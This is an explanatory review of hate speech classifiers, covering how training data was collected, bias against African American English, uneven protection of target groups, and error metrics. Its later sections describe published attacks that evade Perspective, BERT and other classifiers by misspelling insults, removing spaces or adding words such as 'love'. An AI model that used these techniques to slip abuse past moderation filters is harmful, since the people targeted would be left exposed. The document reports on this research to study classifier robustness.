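# Bias and fragility in hate speech detection: African American English, uneven protection of targets, and altered spelling

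## What a hate speech classifier does and how its errors are counted

A hate speech classifier is a program that labels a piece of text, usually a post or comment from a website, as "hateful", "offensive" or "harmless", for example, or scores how hateful it is. Social media companies and newspapers use classifiers because their users write far more than human moderators could read. The Oversight Board, which reviews moderation decisions at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, says in *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* that classifiers on large platforms determine which posts stay up, which come down and which go to a human reviewer. In June, Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* that artificial intelligence already did half of Meta's content review and that the company expected the share to grow by the end of the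 year.

Researchers have documented three failures of these programs. Classifiers flag harmless posts in African American English (AAE), a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary, more often than harmless posts in other varieties. They miss more of the hate speech aimed at some groups than at others. Writers can also sometimes get a hateful post past them by altering the spelling of a few words.

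### From labelled examples to a decision

Developers of a trained classifier collect texts, have annotators label each one, and use a statistical model to find the patterns that best predict the labels, rather than writing rules for recognising hate. *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017) applied this method to about 25,000 tweets, which annotators sorted into hate speech, offensive language and neither. At least three people judged each tweet, and the majority label stood. The researchers then converted each tweet into numbers, chiefly by recording which words and short sequences of words it contained and counting rarer ones more heavily. They used logistic regression, a standard method, to find a weight for each of these features so that the totals matched the annotators' labels as closely as possible. To classify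 a new tweet, the program adds up the weights, converts the totals into a probability for each category and outputs the most likely one.

A hate speech classifier learns what counts as hateful only from annotators' judgements, including their mistaken ones. Davidson and colleagues found a tweet labelled as hate speech that actually protested against a sports team's use of a slur as its name. The annotators had probably skimmed the tweet and noticed the slur.

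A website can rent a classifier by sending each comment to a moderation API, an online service that returns scores, typically between 0 and 1 and often one for each category, such as threats or insults. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), an audit of five commercial moderation APIs, describes how sites use these scores. A site picks a threshold, the score above which it flags a text, and decides whether a flag leads to deletion or a milder step, such as a temporary hold or a warning label. Some sites show the score to a human moderator, who makes the decision. Others send moderators only the posts that score close to the threshold. A blog with no staff may delete everything that scores above the threshold.

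The best-known of these services is Perspective API, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017 and offered for free. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) put its peak traffic at 500 million requests a day. They explain that Jigsaw scaled the scores on a collection in which exactly half the texts were toxic, unlike any real stream of comments, so a score of 0.7 does not mean that seven in ten such comments are toxic. Researchers who relied on the service nonetheless set a cutoff at 0.7 or some other convenient score, often without reporting the choice. The service scored each text without information about who wrote it, to whom, or in reply to what.

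### Word-based models, BERT and language models

Davidson and colleagues built a word-based model, which registers the words and short phrases in a post but very little about how they relate to one another. Researchers later moved to BERT, a neural network that Google released in 2018 after training it on a large body of ordinary text. BERT represents a word differently depending on the words around it, so it can treat "gay" in an insult differently from "gay" in a film review. Researchers turn BERT into a classifier by training it further on labelled posts. For example, in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) trained one BERT classifier on the tweets that Davidson's annotators had labelled five years earlier, so the more capable model still learned what counts as hate speech from the old labels.

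A language-model moderator can work from written instructions instead. An operator gives a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, a rule and a post and asks whether the post breaks the rule. Some operators use the model as it comes, while others first fine-tune it for moderation. "Guard models" such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are fine-tuned but still take the policy as part of the prompt. Operators can then change the definition of hate speech by editing a paragraph, whereas a trained classifier would need thousands of new labels. Hartmann and colleagues warn in their paper on Perspective that whoever writes the prompt now chooses the definition, and that operators keep no better record of changes to prompts than Jigsaw kept of changes to its model.

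The older classifiers are being phased out. Perspective will shut down on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, which cites falling demand for a standalone tool now that AI has advanced. Meta has begun to use language models in enforcement, and the Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announced research towards guidance for companies doing the same. How well the new systems work is disputed. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports that in Meta's tests, its more advanced systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10 percent more violations, but employees told the *Guardian* that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English. Both accounts could be true, since average results over all posts can improve while results for one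 language or dialect get worse.

### Hate speech, offensive language and toxicity

Hate speech attacks people for belonging to a group, such as one defined by race, religion or sexual orientation. Davidson and colleagues counted a tweet as hate speech if it expressed hatred towards a group or was meant to insult or humiliate its members. Offensive language is a wider category that includes swearing and crude terms, whether or not they attack anyone. Toxicity is also wider than hate speech, because Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that is likely to make people leave a discussion, and that covers much ordinary quarrelling.

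The categories overlap, but swearing is not a reliable guide to whether a tweet is hateful. Davidson's classifier wrongly labeled some quotations from rap lyrics as hateful. It also wrongly labeled as harmless a tweet that contained no slurs or curses but denied anyone except Anglo-Saxon Protestants the right to be alive in the United States.

Davidson and colleagues collected tweets by searching for terms from a list of supposed hate words. Annotators judged only 5 percent of the tweets to be hate speech and 76 percent to be merely offensive. A program that labeled both kinds as hate speech would have been wrong about fifteen times for each time it was right. Accusing someone of hate speech is serious, since it can bring a large fine or a prison sentence in Britain, Canada and France. People whose everyday speech contains words that outsiders find offensive are the most exposed to this accusation.

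A toxicity classifier that gives a friendly but profane post a high score may be working as its makers intended. Websites and researchers make a mistake when they treat that score as a measure of hate. Hartmann and colleagues found published hate speech studies that did this without mentioning the difference between toxicity and hate.

### Two kinds of error and one threshold

Suppose a site receives 1,000 posts, of which 100 are hateful. The base rate, the share of all posts that really are hateful, is 10 percent. The table shows invented results for one classifier at two thresholds.

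| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts flagged | 80 | 50 |
| Hateful posts missed | 20 | 50 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 90 | 18 |
| Harmless posts left alone | 810 | 882 |
| False positive rate | 90 of 900 = 10% | 18 of 900 = 2% |
| False negative rate | 20 of 100 = 20% | 50 of 100 = 50% |
| Precision | 80 of 170 = 47% | 50 of 68 = 74% |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the classifier wrongly flags, and the false negative rate is the share of hateful posts that it misses. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful. With the threshold raised from 0.5 to 0.8, the same classifier wrongly flags 72 fewer harmless posts but misses 30 more hateful ones. A threshold can eliminate both kinds of error only if the classifier scores every hateful post above every harmless one.

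Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described this trade-off in a January 2025 speech quoted in Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad, And The Stupid In Meta's New Content Moderation*. He said Meta would require "much higher confidence" before its filters removed a post, and would "catch less bad stuff" in return for removing fewer innocent people's posts.

A single accuracy figure doesn't show whether a classifier mostly flags harmless texts or misses hateful ones. For an audit, Hartmann and colleagues tested Perspective and Google's Natural Language API in 2024 on the same 7,800 texts, half of which were hateful, mostly in an indirect way. Each service labelled a little over 60 percent of the texts correctly. Perspective wrongly flagged 1 percent of the harmless texts and missed 75 percent of the hateful ones, while Google's service wrongly flagged 39 percent and missed 36 percent.

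Precision, unlike the two error rates, depends on the base rate. Davidson's classifier wrongly labeled only about 5 percent of the offensive tweets and 2 percent of the innocuous ones as hate speech. But offensive and innocuous tweets so outnumbered hateful ones that these errors made up more than half of the tweets it labeled hateful, for a precision of 44 percent. It also missed 39 percent of the actual hate speech.

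Companies' own figures need the same care. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a precision of about 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram across all its rules, not just those on hateful content, which means that roughly one removal in eleven or twelve is a mistake. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals in an earlier quarter at less than 0.1 percent of all content. This figure is much lower mainly because the total includes the hundreds of billions of items that nobody had reason to remove. Readers can't tell from these figures what share of hateful posts stayed up or whose posts Meta removed by mistake.

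### African American English and reclaimed slurs

Millions of people in the United States speak AAE. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, stress that not all African Americans speak it and that some of its speakers are not African American. Linguists regard AAE as a language variety with its own rules, though outsiders often take it for slang or careless English. The Linguistic Society of America, in its *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997), called it "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties". Pullum, in *African American Vernacular English Is Not Standard English with Mistakes*, gives some of its rules. "He be singin'" means he sings habitually, not that he is singing now. Speakers can leave out "are" in "How you doin'?", but they cannot drop "am" from "I'm all right" or "was" from "I was cool".

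On Twitter, AAE also has spellings that follow its pronunciation, such as "iont" for "I don't", "sumn" for "something" and "talmbout" for "talking about". Blodgett and colleagues compared tweets worded like those from mostly Black neighbourhoods with tweets in what researchers call White-aligned English, worded like those from mostly white neighbourhoods. A dictionary of more than 600,000 entries lacked 79 percent of the words most typical of the first group and 58 percent of those most typical of the second.

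Some ordinary AAE vocabulary also looks hostile out of context. Harris and colleagues point to "ass", which AAE speakers attach to other words for emphasis and which many white Americans would take as harsher swearing. The most important case is the n-word, a reclaimed slur that many Black Americans use among themselves without hostility but that is an insult from someone outside the group. Gay and lesbian people have reclaimed slurs in a similar way. Spelling is a partial clue. Davidson and colleagues found the form of the n-word ending in "-a" in much everyday talk and associated the "-er" form with hate. But the meaning depends mostly on who is speaking to whom, and a classifier that receives only the text lacks that information. Hartmann and colleagues want any successor to Perspective to accept such context as input, though they concede that this would mean holding more personal data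 about the people whom a leak or misuse could hurt most.

### Authors and targets

A false positive harms the author of a harmless post, who loses the post or some of its readers, while a false negative harms the target group, whose members keep seeing the abuse. Hartmann and colleagues call the first over-moderation and the second under-moderation. The same people can suffer both. For example, a site may delete a Black user's joke to a friend but leave up a racist reply to that user.

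The claim that a classifier is biased against Black people can therefore mean that it silences speakers of AAE or that it leaves Black people unprotected. These problems need separate tests, because a good result on one test is no evidence about the other. Researchers test for the first by comparing false positive rates on harmless posts, grouped by how their authors write. They test for the second by comparing false negative rates on hateful posts, grouped by whom the posts attack.

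Classifiers sometimes flag a harmless post because it names a target group. In Jigsaw's early evaluations, Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic, so a person who merely named a group that others often attack risked losing the post. Reducing one kind of error can also increase another. A site could raise its threshold for posts in AAE to spare many harmless authors, but this would let through more abuse written in AAE, including harassment of other Black people. Harris and colleagues note that Black women, Black disabled people and Black LGBT people face harassment from within the Black community as well as from outside it.

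## How the first training datasets were collected and labelled, 2016–2018

Founta, Djouvas and colleagues estimated in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior* (2018) that abusive posts make up between 0.1 and 3 percent of tweets, depending on the kind of abuse. A random sample of 10,000 tweets would therefore contain only 10 to 300 examples of a given kind, which is very few for training a classifier. Three teams that published labelled tweets between 2016 and 2018 searched for abuse instead, two of them using only search terms. Where they searched affected the errors that classifiers trained on their tweets later made.

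### Three collections of tweets

For *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, Waseem and Hovy (2016) first searched Twitter by hand for common slurs and terms about religious, sexual, gender and ethnic minorities. They noted which words kept turning up in hateful tweets, then collected tweets containing any of 17 search terms. These included "islam terrorism", "asian drive" and "#MKR", the hashtag of the Australian television programme *My Kitchen Rules*, whose viewers often posted sexist remarks about the women competing in it. Over two months they collected 136,052 tweets and labelled about an eighth of them.

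The researchers labelled the tweets themselves, using eleven criteria drawn partly from critical race theory. A tweet counted as offensive if, for example, it used a racial or sexist slur, negatively stereotyped a minority, or criticised one without a well-founded argument. A 25-year-old woman studying gender studies then reviewed the labels. Agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.84, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most disagreements were about sexism. For instance, the researchers had labelled "There just horrible #lemontarts #MKR" as sexist, but the reviewer had not.

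Davidson and colleagues took their search terms from Hatebase, a website listing words and phrases that internet users consider hate speech. The list was broad enough to include "bird" and "charlie". The team found 33,458 users who had tweeted a listed term, downloaded 85.4 million of their tweets, and drew a random sample from those that contained a listed term. Workers on the crowdsourcing site CrowdFlower labelled the sample, with instructions that an offensive word did not by itself make a tweet hate speech. They unanimously labelled only 1.3 percent of the tweets as hate speech. They also tended to treat racist and homophobic words as hateful and sexist ones as merely offensive. In Waseem and Hovy's collection, by contrast, sexist tweets make up nearly two thirds of the hateful ones, so the two collections give classifiers conflicting examples of how to label sexism.

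Founta and colleagues relied less on word lists. They recorded 32 million tweets from Twitter's public stream, a 1 percent sample of all traffic, over eleven days in spring 2017, and removed spam, retweets and non-English tweets. They drew 70,000 of their final 80,000 tweets at random. To include more abusive tweets, they chose the other 10,000 from tweets that a sentiment program rated strongly negative and that contained at least one word from two lists of offensive terms.

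The team also tested its labels in a trial, in which 10 to 20 workers judged each of 88 inappropriate tweets. The workers mostly disagreed about whether to call the tweets offensive, abusive, aggressive, hateful or cyberbullying. The researchers then dropped "cyberbullying", merged "offensive" and "aggressive" into "abusive", and kept "hateful" separate. In the final round, at least four of the five workers agreed on about 56 percent of the tweets. Nearly half the workers came from Venezuela and only a tenth from the United States, so few of them are likely to have known American slang firsthand. In 2019 other researchers found that labels in such datasets correlated with dialect.

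| | Waseem and Hovy | Davidson and colleagues | Founta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 16,914 | 24,802 | 80,000 |
| Sampling | 17 search terms | Hatebase word list | Seven eighths random, one eighth chosen as likely abuse |
| Annotators | The two researchers and one reviewer | Three or more crowd workers per tweet | Five crowd workers per tweet |
| Labels | Sexist 20%, racist 12%, neither 68% | Hate speech 5%, offensive 76%, neither 17% | Hateful 7.5%, abusive 11%, spam 22.5%, normal 59% (shares of all judgements) |

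### How searching for hate creates false cues

Waseem and Hovy collected tweets partly by searching for "#MKR", the hashtag of a cookery contest, so many of the tweets they labelled as sexist were about its contestants. The collection held few harmless tweets that mentioned the same names and subjects. During training, a classifier gives weight to any word that is more common in the hateful tweets than in the rest, even if the word is not hostile. "Kat", the name of a contestant, was among the ten most frequent words in the sexist tweets and became one of the strongest signs of sexism for their own classifier. The strongest signs of racism were nearly all fragments of "Islam" and "Muslim".

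Ordinary testing doesn't reveal the mistake. Researchers usually train on part of a collection and test on the rest. Both parts come from the same searches, so a contestant's name predicts sexism in the test tweets too.

Waseem and Hovy defended their method by arguing that a search for a loaded word also returns harmless uses of it, such as a tweet objecting to a ban on Muslims entering a country, and that a classifier needs those examples to learn the difference. This works only if the search returns enough of them. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) checked this in *Detection of Abusive Language* by listing the words most strongly associated with abuse in two of the collections. In Founta's tweets, these were nearly all swear words, insults and slurs. In Waseem and Hovy's, they included "commentator", "football", "announcer" and "sport", because many of the sexist tweets complained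 about women commentating on football.

Wiegand and colleagues then trained a classifier on Waseem and Hovy's tweets and ran it on 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport. It labelled 70 percent of them as abusive, but at most 5 percent were, so no more than one in fourteen of the tweets it flagged was abusive.

They also measured how much the classifier's test score depended on such words. They used the F1 score, which combines precision with recall, the share of hateful texts that a classifier finds:

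F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The classifier's F1 on Waseem and Hovy's tweets, averaged across labels, was 80.5 percent. Deleting 25 topic words that have nothing to do with abuse reduced it to 74.7 percent, and deleting the 17 search terms instead reduced it to 76.3 percent. The problem is larger than these drops suggest, because the researchers looked for topic words only among the hundred words most strongly associated with abuse.

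Wiegand and colleagues found that two accounts had written more than 70 percent of the sexist tweets in Waseem and Hovy's collection, and that a single account had written 99 percent of the racist ones. A classifier could therefore do well on the racist tweets by learning one person's favourite subjects and phrases. Two other teams had reported good results from giving their classifiers information about each tweet's author, but they had tested this only on the same collection.

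Random sampling also has a drawback. About 76 percent of the abusive tweets in Founta's collection contain an openly abusive word, compared with 44 percent in Waseem and Hovy's. A classifier trained on Founta's more representative collection therefore gets proportionally fewer examples of stereotypes, sarcasm and other abuse that doesn't depend on an insulting word.

### Why "I am a gay man" scored as toxic

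False cues can arise without a keyword search because abusive people use some words so often. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, found that this was why early toxicity classifiers gave "I am a gay man" a high score. The researchers, who worked at Jigsaw, trained a neural network on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. The word "gay" appeared in 3 percent of the toxic comments but in 0.5 percent of all comments. Roughly one comment in ten was toxic, so these figures imply that more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. "Heterosexual" was slightly less common in toxic comments than in comments overall.

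The network could use the surrounding words to tell an insult from a self-description. But the training data contained so few harmless uses of "gay" that treating the word itself as toxic added little error during training. Toxic comments also tended to be short, which made the network particularly likely to misclassify short, harmless sentences containing the word.

To measure the problem, Dixon and colleagues wrote sentence templates and inserted about 50 identity terms into each. Whatever the term, some templates were harmless, such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything", and others were toxic, such as "I hate all [term]". This produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Every term appeared in the same kinds of sentence, so a higher error rate for one term suggested that the term itself caused the errors. Later researchers used similar tests to compare how well classifiers protect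 different target groups.

To correct the imbalance, the researchers added 4,620 Wikipedia passages containing the most affected terms, enough to bring the share of toxic examples for each term into line with the collection as a whole. They balanced short and long comments separately. They assumed that encyclopedia text was harmless, and a check of 1,000 passages found that 99.5 percent were, so the method needed hardly any new labelling. To test whether extra text of any kind would help, they trained another network with 4,620 randomly chosen Wikipedia passages.

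They summed up the unevenness of the false positives in one number:

False positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPR(t)|

Here FPR is the false positive rate on all the template sentences, FPR(t) is the rate on those containing term t, and the sum runs over all the terms. The sum would be zero if every term had the same rate. The added examples cut it from 74.1 to 52.9, while the random passages raised it slightly, to 77.7. With the added examples, the same measure for false negatives fell from 36.7 to 30.7, and the network did about as well as before on ordinary comments. But about 70 percent of the unevenness in false positives remained. The remedy also works only for terms that someone has thought to list, and the templates are far simpler than most real comments.

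Dixon and colleagues distinguished this kind of bias from unfairness, which depends on how a site uses the scores. If a site deletes high-scoring comments, it makes it harder for people to discuss gay life. If moderators instead review every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, harmless comments containing "gay" may appear sooner than others.

### Comparing groups without choosing a threshold

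Because false positive rates change with the threshold, researchers also use the AUC, short for "area under the curve", which depends only on how a classifier ranks texts:

AUC = the probability that a random toxic text scores higher than a random harmless one

An AUC of 1 means that every toxic text outranks every harmless one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Calculating it separately for each group can hide bias, however. Suppose a classifier adds 0.4 to the score of every text that mentions gay people. It may still rank the toxic texts about gay people above the harmless ones, for a perfect AUC within the group, even though harmless texts about gay people now outrank toxic texts about everyone else. Dixon and colleagues proposed the "pinned AUC" to catch this:

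Pinned AUC for a group = AUC of (a sample of texts about the group + an equally large sample of all texts)

The inflated harmless texts now compete with toxic texts from the general sample, so the pinned AUC falls.

The Jigsaw team soon found a flaw in its own measure, pinned AUC. In *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) removed half of the harmless sentences containing "gay" from the template test. The pinned AUC of Perspective's first version rose from 0.87 to 0.91 for that term, although the classifier had not changed, because there were fewer harmless sentences about gay people for it to rank too high. Real comments are just as unbalanced. In a large collection that the team labelled, 28 percent of comments mentioning homosexuality were toxic, compared with 8 percent of all comments.

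*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) replaced the pinned AUC with three separate AUCs. In the table, G⁺ and G⁻ are the toxic and harmless texts about the group, and B⁺ and B⁻ are the toxic and harmless texts in the rest of the data, the background.

| Measure | Formula | What a low value means |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | AUC(G⁻ + G⁺) | The classifier confuses toxic and harmless texts about the group |
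| Background positive, subgroup negative (BPSN) AUC | AUC(B⁺ + G⁻) | Harmless texts about the group outrank other toxic texts, so false positives are likely |
| Background negative, subgroup positive (BNSP) AUC | AUC(B⁻ + G⁺) | Toxic texts about the group rank below other harmless texts, so misses are likely |

On the template sentences, Perspective's first version had a subgroup AUC of 0.98 for "homosexual" but a BPSN AUC of 0.43, which means it scored a harmless sentence containing the word as more toxic than a toxic sentence without it more often than not. In a later version, which Jigsaw trained with Dixon's remedy, the BPSN AUC rose from 0.43 to 0.91 for "homosexual" and from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay".

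The gains were smaller on real comments. The later version did better on short comments, for which Jigsaw had added the most examples, but scores for comments of all lengths changed much less. Even among short comments, results did not improve for those about Black and Asian people, groups for which Jigsaw had added no harmless examples.

A classifier can also rank all the toxic texts above all the harmless ones and still score harmless texts about one group higher than other harmless texts. Borkan and colleagues measured this with the "negative average equality gap":

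Gap = ½ − the probability that a random text from B⁻ scores higher than a random text from G⁻

A gap of zero means no shift in scores. For "black", the later version of Perspective had a perfect BPSN AUC on the template sentences but a gap of 0.32, so harmless sentences with the word scored higher than other harmless sentences 82 percent of the time. A site that set its threshold too low would flag more harmless sentences with the word than without it.

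### High scores that did not carry over

By 2018 two teams had reported F1 scores of 93 and 94 percent for neural networks tested on Waseem and Hovy's tweets, but errors in the tests had inflated both scores. The results suggested that hate speech detection on Twitter was nearly solved, although the large platforms were still struggling to detect hate automatically. In 2019 Arango, Pérez and Poblete reran both teams' code and reported the errors in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*. One team had used the whole collection, including the test tweets, to work out how its system should represent words. The other had made extra copies of the hateful tweets before setting some aside for testing, so its network had already seen many of the test tweets in training. Correcting these errors lowered the average F1 scores to 73 and 80 percent.

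The corrected scores still came from a single collection of tweets. Arango and colleagues also trained both systems on Waseem and Hovy's tweets and tested them on 9,000 tweets from a 2019 competition on detecting hate speech against immigrants and women. Each system had an average F1 of about 47 percent and missed about 87 percent of the hateful tweets.

The concentration of authors helps to explain the collapse. Arango and colleagues re-split Waseem and Hovy's collection so that no author's tweets appeared in both training and testing, and average F1 fell to 44 and 35 percent. They also calculated that a program that did nothing but recognise the two most prolific hateful authors would have scored 87 percent on the original collection.

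Arango and colleagues then tried to repair the collection by limiting each author to 250 tweets per label and adding hateful tweets from Davidson's dataset. The new collection was half the size, but the two systems now found 64 and 87 percent of the hateful tweets in the competition data. Arango and colleagues present this as better generalisation, which is only partly true, because much of the improvement came from flagging more tweets overall, hateful or not. The systems also wrongly flagged 58 and 68 percent of the harmless tweets, up from 4 and 7 percent, and average F1 rose only to 52 and 54 percent.

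Other comparisons also suggest that the training data mattered more than the classifier's design. Wiegand and colleagues trained the same classifier on several datasets and tested each version on Wikipedia comments. The version trained on Founta's tweets had an average F1 of 85 percent, close to the 88 percent of a version trained on Wikipedia comments. The version trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets scored 61 percent. False cues may not explain the whole difference, because annotators of different datasets also followed different definitions. Wiegand and colleagues merged all the labels into "abuse" and "no abuse" to compare the datasets, but the merged labels still reflected those different definitions.

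Researchers were still using the older collections in 2025. *Efficient Hate Speech Detection* (2025), which compares 38 models, describes both Waseem and Hovy's tweets and Davidson's as widely used, and *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025), a study of large language models, counts Davidson's among three "widely adopted" sets. *Efficient Hate Speech Detection* merges Davidson's hate speech and offensive language into one "hateful" class, which then covers 83 percent of the tweets. Davidson and colleagues built the collection to teach models the difference between the two, but a model can score well on the merged labels without being able to tell hatred from swearing.

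Newer collections often repeat the old methods. In *Web(er) of Hate*, Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) surveyed 135 datasets in 36 languages and found that keyword search was still the most common way to choose texts, used at least in part for 73 of them. Seventy datasets drew on Twitter, and 23 came with no definition of hate speech.

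## Spelling changes defeat the early classifiers, 2017–2020

Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2019) point out in *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* that the people who wrote the comments in the early training collections had no filter to get past, so they had no reason to disguise their insults. Commenters do have a reason once a site starts deleting posts automatically. Email spammers have long misspelled words to get past filters, and between 2017 and 2020 several teams found that the same trick worked on toxicity and hate speech classifiers. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, so the figures below don't show how well altered spelling works today.

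### Nine phrases on Perspective's demonstration page

Jigsaw launched Perspective with a web page where anyone could type a phrase and see its toxicity score. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (February 2017), Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues altered the insulting words in nine hostile phrases that the page offered as examples, misspelling some words and breaking up others with punctuation or spaces. The phrases scored between 79 and 91 percent before the changes and between 2 and 20 percent after them. Swapping two letters in "stupid" lowered the score of "It's stupid and wrong" from 89 to 17 percent.

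The researchers assumed an attacker who could keep altering the text until the score dropped, so their results don't measure the effect of an average typo. Perspective was "somewhat robust" to random misspellings. But an alteration that worked in one phrase was likely to work in others, so a determined user could have compiled a dictionary of effective alterations.

Perspective also made the opposite error, rating harmless phrases as toxic. When the researchers negated the nine phrases, turning "It's stupid and wrong" into "It's not stupid and wrong", the scores stayed between 65 and 84 percent. The scores evidently depended more on individual words than on what a sentence meant.

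Jigsaw welcomed the research and said the tool was still in development, according to the BBC's *Google's troll-hunting AI fooled by typos*. The tool had improved by the time Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues repeated the test in *All You Need is "Love"* (2018). The same altered phrases scored between 38 and 94 percent.

### What happens to a misspelled "idiot"

A word-based model has a fixed vocabulary, usually the words in its training texts. If someone types "idiiot" instead of "idiot", and "idiiot" isn't in that vocabulary, the model either ignores it or replaces it with a placeholder used for every unknown word. What the model learned about "idiot" then has no effect.

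The placeholder's effect depends on the training data. Gröndahl and colleagues tested a neural network whose training on a small set of tweets about refugees and Muslims had led it to treat unknown words as a sign of harmlessness. It correctly labelled 89 percent of Davidson's merely offensive tweets as not hateful, far more than any similar classifier, but only because its vocabulary lacked more than 40 percent of the words in the average tweet.

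BERT's vocabulary contains fragments as well as whole words. When a word is missing, BERT takes the longest fragment that matches its beginning, then repeats the process with the rest. *Noisy Text Data* (2020) gives the example of "natuee", a misspelling of "nature", which becomes "nat", "ue" and "e". "Idiiot" would also be split, perhaps into "id", "ii" and "ot". These fragments appear in many unrelated words, and they rarely appeared together as an insult in the text used to train BERT.

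Fragments can also help. If a writer runs two words together, BERT may still find one of them whole. *Neural Word Decomposition Models for Abusive Language Detection* (2019) suggests that fragments could be very useful for text with typos and missing spaces. The effect of a typo depends heavily on which word it changes, and someone trying to evade a filter would naturally alter the insult. In *Adv-BERT* (2020), BERT's accuracy at judging whether a text is positive or negative fell from 93 to 69 percent after a single typo in the most informative word, but only to 92 percent after a typo in the least informative one.

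A character-based model looks at short runs of letters. The misspelling "idiiot" keeps two of the three three-letter runs in "idiot" ("idi" and "iot", but not "dio") and all four of its two-letter runs, so the model still has most of its evidence. A more thorough alteration would remove more.

Adding a friendly word works differently, because it leaves the insult intact. With logistic regression, the score depends on the sum of the words' weights:

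Score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = a starting value + the sum of the word weights

Suppose the starting value is −1, "idiot" has a weight of 3, "love" has a weight of −2, and all other words have a weight of 0. A post containing "idiot" has a z of 2 and scores 0.88. Adding "love" reduces z to 0 and the score to 0.50, although the post is just as insulting. Gröndahl and colleagues describe this as judging by "prevalence" when hate speech is a matter of "presence". Conversely, adding a swear word to "I love you" raised its Perspective score from 0.02 to 0.77.

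### Seven classifiers under attack

Gröndahl and colleagues rebuilt seven published classifiers. Two were character-based and trained on about 116,000 Wikipedia comments that annotators had labelled for personal attacks. The other five were word-based and trained on tweets, including Davidson's collection and Waseem and Hovy's. Four of these five were neural networks with either a CNN+GRU or an LSTM design.

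The team wrote programs that altered only the hateful texts in each test set. The programs swapped letters or replaced letters with digits, added or removed spaces, or added 10 to 50 unrelated words to the end of the text. The table gives each classifier's F1 for the hateful class, in percent. A classifier that finds no hateful texts scores zero.

| Classifier and training data | Unaltered | Letters swapped | Digits for letters | Spaces added | Spaces removed | Common words added |
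|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character-based logistic regression, Wikipedia | 75 | 60 | 61 | 75 | 54 | 48 |
| Character-based neural network, Wikipedia | 75 | 55 | 59 | 75 | 56 | 50 |
| Word-based logistic regression, Davidson (three labels) | 50 | 30 | 4 | 18 | 1 | 48 |
| CNN+GRU, Davidson (two labels) | 43 | 31 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| CNN+GRU, Waseem and Hovy | 76 | 27 | 9 | 43 | 0 | 64 |
| LSTM, Waseem and Hovy | 70 | 40 | 19 | 42 | 0 | 27 |
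| CNN+GRU, refugees and Muslims | 69 | 23 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 18 |

Removing the spaces worked so well against word-based models because it turned a whole tweet into one unknown word. Adding extra words hardly affected the three-label classifier, because its main alternative to "hate speech" was "offensive", and ordinary words did not make a tweet look offensive.

The researchers then altered word boundaries and added one friendly word, "love". Together, these changes reduced F1 to 1 percent or less for every word-based classifier, and to 52 and 55 percent for the character-based ones. Perspective's scores for Hosseini's nine phrases fell from 0.88–0.99 to 0.15–0.37, below the 0.40 cutoff under which it labelled text "unlikely to be considered toxic".

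Gröndahl and colleagues concluded that character-based models were the best protection, and the results fit how these models work. But part of the difference may come from the texts, because both character-based models worked on Wikipedia comments, which averaged 84 words, while the word-based ones worked on tweets of about 20 words.

### BERT did little better

Kurita and colleagues tested newer models, including BERT, on Wikipedia comments and tweets. They assumed an attacker who could not see the classifier's scores but could study public data. They used 1.8 million labelled comments to list the 50,000 words most associated with toxicity, then altered those words wherever they appeared in the test texts. They scrambled a word's inner letters, substituted similar-looking characters or replaced the word with a similarly spelled one. They also repeated harmless parts of the comment as a distraction.

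BERT's recall on the Wikipedia comments fell from 91 to about 60 percent, and on the tweets from 72 to 34 percent. A simple word-based logistic regression fell further on the Wikipedia comments, from 82 to 34 percent. Most of BERT's loss came from the altered words, since the distracting text alone reduced its recall to only 88 percent.

An altered insult matters only if people can still read it. Kurita and colleagues asked ten people to rate the toxicity of original and altered versions of 200 comments, never showing anyone both versions of the same comment. The ratings of the two versions did not differ by a statistically significant amount.

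### Character-level models

Gröndahl's results favour character-based models, but Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, found the opposite. They tested classifiers that label film reviews as positive or negative, trying every permitted one-letter change to a review until one altered the label. A word-based network's accuracy fell from 79 to 59 percent, a character-based one's from 70 to 33 percent, and BERT's from 90 to 46 percent. With two changes, BERT's accuracy fell to 25 percent.

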